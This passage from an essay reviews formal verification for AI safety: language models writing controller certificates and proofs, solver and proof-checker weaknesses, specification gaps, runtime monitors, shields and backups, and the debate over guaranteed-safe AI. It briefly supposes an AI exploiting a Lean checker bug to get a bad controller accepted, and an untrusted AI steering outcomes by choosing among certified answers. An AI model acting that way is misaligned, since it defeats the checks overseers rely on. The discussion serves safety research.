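The headline figure of 81 also overstates how much control design took place. Only 37 of the 105 systems required the model to design a controller, and for the rest it just had to find a certificate. Cao and colleagues report results by tier and by type of task, but not separately for those 37.

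### Solver verdicts and kernel-checked proofs

The same experiments included five earlier methods, most of which train neural networks. Of the 51 systems that at least one of these methods supports, they certified 19 by their own standards, and LLM2Cert certified 40. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 19 against the exact mathematical conditions, only 11 passed.

For four of the eight certificates that failed, dReal had returned "δ-sat", which means a possible counterexample falls within its numerical tolerance and may not be real. The other four came from a method that relies on floating-point optimisation, where rounding can hide a small violation. Some of the earlier methods also leave out a small region around the resting point. All four certificates from the bound-propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues passed.

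"Verified" meant something different in each method, and in eight cases it meant a weaker claim than the exact theorem. The recheck doesn't show that those eight systems are unsafe, or even that their certificates are wrong. An engineer may not care what happens within a hundredth of a unit of the resting point.

Even a definite solver verdict is weaker evidence than a Lean proof. When a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can substitute the numbers into the condition and see that it fails. When it answers "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists, LLM2Cert accepts the answer without checking it. Unlike the opaque program in the shift roster example, the solver then provides no result that others can check. A Lean proof is a complete argument that the kernel, or a second checker written by someone else, can recheck.

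LLM2Cert accepts both solver results and Lean proofs. For the 81 successes, solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions and Lean settled 43, so most of the guarantee still depends on large solvers being free of relevant bugs. When Cao and colleagues sent every condition to Lean, they obtained complete proofs for 64 of the 81 certificates. The average time per certificate was almost ten minutes, compared with about four seconds for the certificates that solvers could verify on their own. Lean was much better at conditions with sines, cosines or exponentials, proving 34 of the 40 certificates for non-polynomial systems, while the solvers verified 18.

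Lean can have bugs too. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which exploits a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 to make a bogus proof appear checked. Version 4.34.0-rc1 fixes the bug. Cao and colleagues used 4.32.2, an affected version. There is no sign that their model exploited the bug, and anyone can recheck the saved proofs with a corrected version. But an AI trying to get a bad controller accepted would look for this kind of flaw.

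### Trains, animal populations and control envelopes

Many real controllers make discrete decisions about continuous motion. A train's speed changes smoothly, for example, while its computer decides once a second whether to brake. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 with KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for such hybrid systems. Some of the problems they worked on are games in which the controller has to succeed whatever its surroundings do.

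GPT-5 analyses the problem and proposes a proof script. The theorem prover KeYmaera X runs the script, and GPT-5 summarises what went wrong before the next attempt. Kabra and colleagues tested this on five hard cases that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve, with a limit of eight runs and $24 of model calls per proof. GPT-5 proved all five. When it received the full record of past attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. One of the cases, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, took GPT-5 about 45 minutes to prove and had taken a human expert three days.

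In another case, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can add animals but not remove them, and it doesn't know when it will next have the chance. The two populations follow

dx/dt = ax − bxy, dy/dt = dxy − gy

where x is the prey, y is the predators and the other letters are positive constants. If x = g/d and y = a/b, both rates are zero and the populations stay where they are. So the department can add g/d − x prey and a/b − y predators and then wait for as long as necessary, provided that neither population starts above its resting level and both resting levels are above the minimum. GPT-5 turned this into a 49-line proof that holds for all values of the constants. The script sends its arithmetic to the SMT solver Z3, so this proof also depends on a solver.

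Kabra and colleagues then asked for a control envelope, a verified family of permitted actions, rather than just a proof that a winning strategy exists. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and has a controller that can choose a new action once a second. Ignoring air resistance, the train needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. It needs 220 metres if it coasts for one second before braking, and about 230 if it spends that second accelerating at half a metre per second squared. With 225 metres of clear track, the envelope therefore permits coasting and braking but not that acceleration. Any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe, however it chooses among the permitted actions.

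GPT-5 produced verified envelopes for four of the five cases within a budget of $10 each. The exception was apparently the cooling system, which used the whole budget. These results are weaker evidence of invention because the researchers described the desired strategy in plain language. For the animal populations, they told GPT-5 to bring the system to its resting point as soon as possible. In two of the four successful cases, the chemical reaction and the pair of oscillators, the task was to find safe starting conditions, and no controller had to make repeated decisions.

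### Did general-purpose models make TA2 unnecessary?

When ARIA cancelled TA2, Dalrymple told ARIA he expected many of the necessary capabilities "to come online soon by default". A year later, the evidence supports his prediction about proof writing and, for small systems, about finding certificates.

| Work | Model | Trained for the task? | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | Purpose-built | Yes | Lean versions of the Olympiad problems |
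| Anthropic, Fermat | Internal general-purpose model | No | A one-line goal, a platform for coordinating agents |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Prompts and the feedback loop |
| Kabra and colleagues | GPT-5 | No | Prompts, the feedback loop, a strategy for each envelope |

The KeYmaera X result is especially good evidence because few proofs in KeYmaera X's language are online for a model to learn from. GPT-5 was already public when ARIA made its decision.

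Software verification shows the same trend. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove the correctness of one step of a compiler, a program that translates code from one language to another. The model wrote about 7,800 lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, in roughly 96 hours. Its template was a comparable 5,300-line proof that had taken experts several months. The model also proved, with a counterexample, that part of the template's argument fails in the new setting. The difficulty was the length of the proof, since the program to verify already existed, whereas LLM2Cert's proofs are short and much of the difficulty is in choosing what to prove.

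Language models still leave a good deal of work for people. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed without the coordinating platform because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a researcher at the software company Galois found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude could complete many difficult proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager".

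The evidence is much weaker for the part of TA2 about training high-performing controllers. LLM2Cert and Kabra and colleagues' system both produce short formulas, not large neural networks, and LLM2Cert's prompt includes an instruction to try constant and linear controllers first. Dalrymple's specifications need bounds on probabilities, which neither system provides. Neither team compared its controllers' performance with that of uncertified ones, a comparison TA2 was meant to make. Control envelopes might narrow this gap, because a large neural network could choose among the permitted actions while a simple monitor blocks the rest. The network itself would then need no safety proof.

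## From a checked proof to a safe system in operation

Suppose a proof checker has accepted a controller for the train in the control-envelope example. The train is travelling at 20 metres per second with 225 metres of clear track ahead, and the specification says it must stop before the clear track ends. The controller may let the train coast for one second before braking, because coasting and braking together take 220 metres. The proof is correct, and the railway installs the controller. Passengers can still come to harm if the specification leaves something out, if the train doesn't behave as the world-model predicts, or if the on-board computer runs something other than the function in the proof.

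### A specification that permits too much

A train that never leaves the station meets this specification, and so does one that stops in a tunnel full of smoke. Engineers can rule out both with extra requirements, but somebody has to think of those requirements first, and the checker does not flag missing ones.

Experts miss such gaps even in tiny programs. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result.

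An automatic test found the gap. It starts from an example with a known answer, here [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and the specification has to accept that answer. The test then corrupts the answer, for instance by deleting an element, and the specification has to reject the result. The faulty specification accepts [2]. The test depends on good examples and on corruptions that resemble mistakes programs really make.

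Engineers could test a controller's specification in a similar way, using journeys they already know are good or bad. A journey of zero metres would expose the first gap, but the tests would cover the smoky tunnel only if somebody included it. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, so tools should make good use of the user's attention. One such tool, TiCoder, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. Those were benchmark problems with one user each, whereas a power grid affects millions of people who may disagree about acceptable risk.

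Many controllers may satisfy the same specification, so an untrusted AI can still have some influence over what happens by choosing among them. In its 2025 call, ARIA therefore asked for certificates of uniqueness as well as correctness, so that the AI could only give the one acceptable answer or no answer.

### A world-model that is wrong

The proof for the train assumes that the brakes deliver 1 metre per second squared. Suppose wet leaves on the rails reduce this to 0.8. The controller coasts for one second, as the proof allows, and then brakes with 205 metres of clear track left. The train needs 250 metres to stop, so it passes the end of the clear track at about 8.5 metres per second, or 30 kilometres an hour. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees that the train stops in time only if it brakes at the assumed rate.

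A more cautious world-model would assume only that the braking rate is between 0.7 and 1. The proof has to hold for every rate in that range, and the controller may coast for a second only if it has at least 306 metres of clear track. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it includes everything the real train might do, along with some things it never will. This caution requires a longer gap between trains. If ice reduces the rate to 0.5, the guarantee lapses again, so the railway needs measurements to justify the range.

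### The program that runs

An engineer typically trains a neural network in one piece of software, exports it to another format for the verifier, and runs a third version on the device. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how these versions come to differ. Some export tools record only the operations the network performs on one sample input, so a branch that the sample doesn't trigger can be missing from the exported version. A different convention for padding or the order of an array's dimensions can also change what the network computes without producing an error.

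Rounding causes another difference, because most proofs use exact real numbers but networks often run on 32-bit floating-point numbers. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

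Whether this matters depends on the margin in the proof. In the two-variable system that LLM2Cert solved, the barrier function B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the unit circle. The slope of B there is 2, so an error of size e in the control changes this rate by at most 2e. Any error below 0.15 is therefore harmless, and rounding errors in such a short formula are about a million times smaller. The margin must also cover the time between updates, because the proof assumes that the control changes continuously. A Lyapunov function has almost no margin near the resting point.

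TorchLean uses a single definition of the network, written in Lean, for training, running and verification. Lean can interpret this definition with several kinds of arithmetic, and each requires trust in something different.

| Arithmetic | What Lean can establish | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Theorems about the mathematical function | That the device computes something close to it |
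| Intervals | Bounds that contain the true result | Any operation whose bounds have no proof yet |
| Bit-level model of 32-bit numbers | For basic operations without overflow, agreement with a mathematical model of rounding | That the processor behaves like the model |
| Code for graphics processors | Nothing about the code itself | That it computes the specified operation, which tests can support |

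The bit-level model is slow. George and colleagues timed the search for violations, one stage of training a controller with its Lyapunov function. It took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean, roughly 80,000 times as long. In practice, fast software therefore has to do the searching while Lean checks the results, and the processor that runs the controller must still be trusted. Dalrymple's stretch goals for TA1 had included a remedy, a compiler that turns a network into a program with high assurance that the program implements exactly the verified function.

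### Monitor, shield and backup

All these assumptions can fail after the controller goes into service, so objective (d) of TA2 included defences that work while the system is running.

A monitor compares incoming measurements with the proof's assumptions. On the train, it would measure the deceleration each time the brakes come on and raise an alarm if it was lower than assumed. This requires a sensor for every assumption that matters, and the measurements must reveal a problem before it causes harm. If rain began after the last stop, the monitor has no braking data since the rain began and can't detect a problem until the train already depends on its brakes. Briefly testing the brakes between stations would help.

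A shield checks each action before the system carries it out. The verifier works out every state the action could lead to and blocks the action if any of them is unacceptable. For this to work, the world-model must accurately predict the next few moments, the verifier must answer before the action is due, and at least one acceptable action must always be available.

That last action comes from the backup controller, which for a train applies full braking. The shield must switch to the backup while it can still stop the train. Full braking takes 200 metres. After one second of coasting, the train has 205 metres of track left, which is enough. After another second it has 185, which is too little, although the end of the track is still far ahead. The shield therefore has to check whether the backup could still stop the train after the next action, since a check for immediate danger would come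 too late.

Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier checks only a short way ahead, at least two time steps, that the main controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover. Long-term safety depends on the backup, so the main controller can be a network far too large to verify.

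But the backup has to work in the same conditions that set off the alarm. If the alarm is about weak brakes, the figure of 200 metres is wrong too. At a braking rate of 0.7, the train needs 286 metres, so with 225 metres left it can no longer stop in time. The railway has to calculate the switching point from the worst braking rate it wants the train to survive. A train can at least stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and shutting down a power grid causes the blackout the controller was supposed to prevent. Ammann's 2026 thesis therefore treats the main controller, monitor and backup as one system whose combined behaviour needs a certificate.

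### A measured result from a simulated satellite

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor tested on a satellite that approaches another in orbit and has to stay within a safe region. Six numbers describe the satellite's relative position and velocity, and its thrusters receive a new command every tenth of a second. The monitor checks the satellite's neural barrier function during operation instead of verifying it everywhere in advance. At each step, it calculates which states the satellite could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on thrust. If any of them is unsafe, it checks the barrier conditions along the part of the boundary that the satellite could reach.

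The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. Full advance verification of one network had not finished after two hours. On another network, which was known to be invalid, the monitor raised warnings in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so some of these runs may have been harmless. A longer lookahead gives the backup more time but also produces more warnings.

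Henzinger and colleagues also prove when such a monitor can be trusted. If it observes the system every ε seconds and must guarantee the next h seconds, each check must finish within ε and cover 2ε + h. A check can take up to ε to finish, and the next result can arrive up to ε later, when the guarantee must still extend h seconds ahead. The average check takes 16 milliseconds, well below the limit of 100, but the theorem requires every check to meet that limit. Checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where more of the boundary is within reach, and a backup may also react too late there.

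The prediction depends on a world-model too. If a thruster jams and pushes harder than the assumed maximum, the satellite can leave the predicted region, and the guarantee no longer holds. The experiment measured how fast the monitor was and how often it raised a warning, but not whether a backup could then have saved the satellite.

### The cost in performance

TA2 was meant to show that certified controllers could outperform uncertified ones. ARIA's 2025 call gave loops of language-model agents as an example of the uncertified competition. ARIA planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026, and the teams were to deliver products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027. ARIA has since changed the purpose of that part of the programme. Neither Ammann's 2026 thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports a comparison between certified and uncertified controllers at realistic scale.

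The closest evidence is still the simulated vehicle experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which measured only the property that the training had enforced.

A fair comparison would have to include performance in bad conditions, as Dalrymple intended, as well as in ordinary ones. A train that keeps 306 metres of clear track ordinarily looks worse than one that keeps 220, because fewer trains fit on the line, but the extra distance matters when the rails are wet. The comparison should also count the time the system spends under its slower backup, since a controller with an excellent certificate may be of little use if the shield overrides it every few minutes.

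### Objections that apply to narrow controllers

The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). It targets a paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro on provably safe systems and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. A commenter complained that Dickson answers Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims and then treats *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* as if it were the same proposal.

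Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the code was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. At best, Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

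Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A claim that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. She adds that a guarantee covering a short period is often enough, because the system can switch to a backup when the guarantee runs out. For narrow controllers, the two therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ammann is defending roughly what Dickson considers achievable, and they dispute whether the approximations can be good enough to be useful. The approximations can be good enough for the train because engineers can measure braking rates.

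Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, disagrees more sharply. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second argument is weak because the guarantee for the train depends on the braking rate, which the monitor checks.

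Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Ammann answers that a model that allows for uncertainty needs only ranges of values. This answer is convincing for a train's speed and position, but much less so for a human body.

Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof, because it may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but concedes that people would still have to trust the hardware. Her 2026 thesis still lists the problem as open.

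Finally, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not much with modelling and specification, at least until it was so advanced that the help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling soon. The Fermat proof and LLM2Cert don't settle this disagreement, because they concern proofs, where the two agreed AI would help, and people supplied the equations of each system to LLM2Cert.

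Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the field was young and that ARIA was funding projects that would serve as tests.

### Objections to proving general AI safe

Hatfield-Dodds's strongest point is that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of powerful general AI to argue that it is important. A proof about a train is evidence only for the feasibility argument.

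In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. Ammann largely agrees, but says the guarantee concerns what happens in the world-model, which may contain small networks but nothing as large as a frontier model. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro describes a gatekeeper that checks a proof before any of the AI's output can affect the world. The difficulty then shifts to the specification, because the gatekeeper needs a formal definition of harm for everything the AI might do.

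DNA synthesis shows how hard that definition can be to write. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. As a cautious substitute, Ammann suggests rejecting any sequence whose proteins might let a virus enter human cells. She admits that this would also block some useful therapies and is beyond current capabilities. Dickson had already noted that DNA can cause harm in other ways, which this test would miss.

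Omohundro instead proposes that a biosafety board keep a list of permitted sequences, and that the proof show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is much easier to prove, because people have already made the biological judgement. Dickson's objection was about proving that a sequence is harmless, which this proof does not attempt.

Conversation is harder still because, as Dickson points out, the designer of a chatbot cannot know where an answer will end up or whom it will mislead. Ammann agrees and considers her approach unsuitable for chatbots. Yet she also presents it as a way to use AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, and a commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. In her essay, she proposes keeping such a system contained and releasing only solutions that pass the checks, in domains with a solid scientific basis such as power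 grids and supply chains. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad coverage, and that more secure infrastructure will limit the damage an uncontrolled AI could do. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within these limits, but Ammann's essay gives no estimate.
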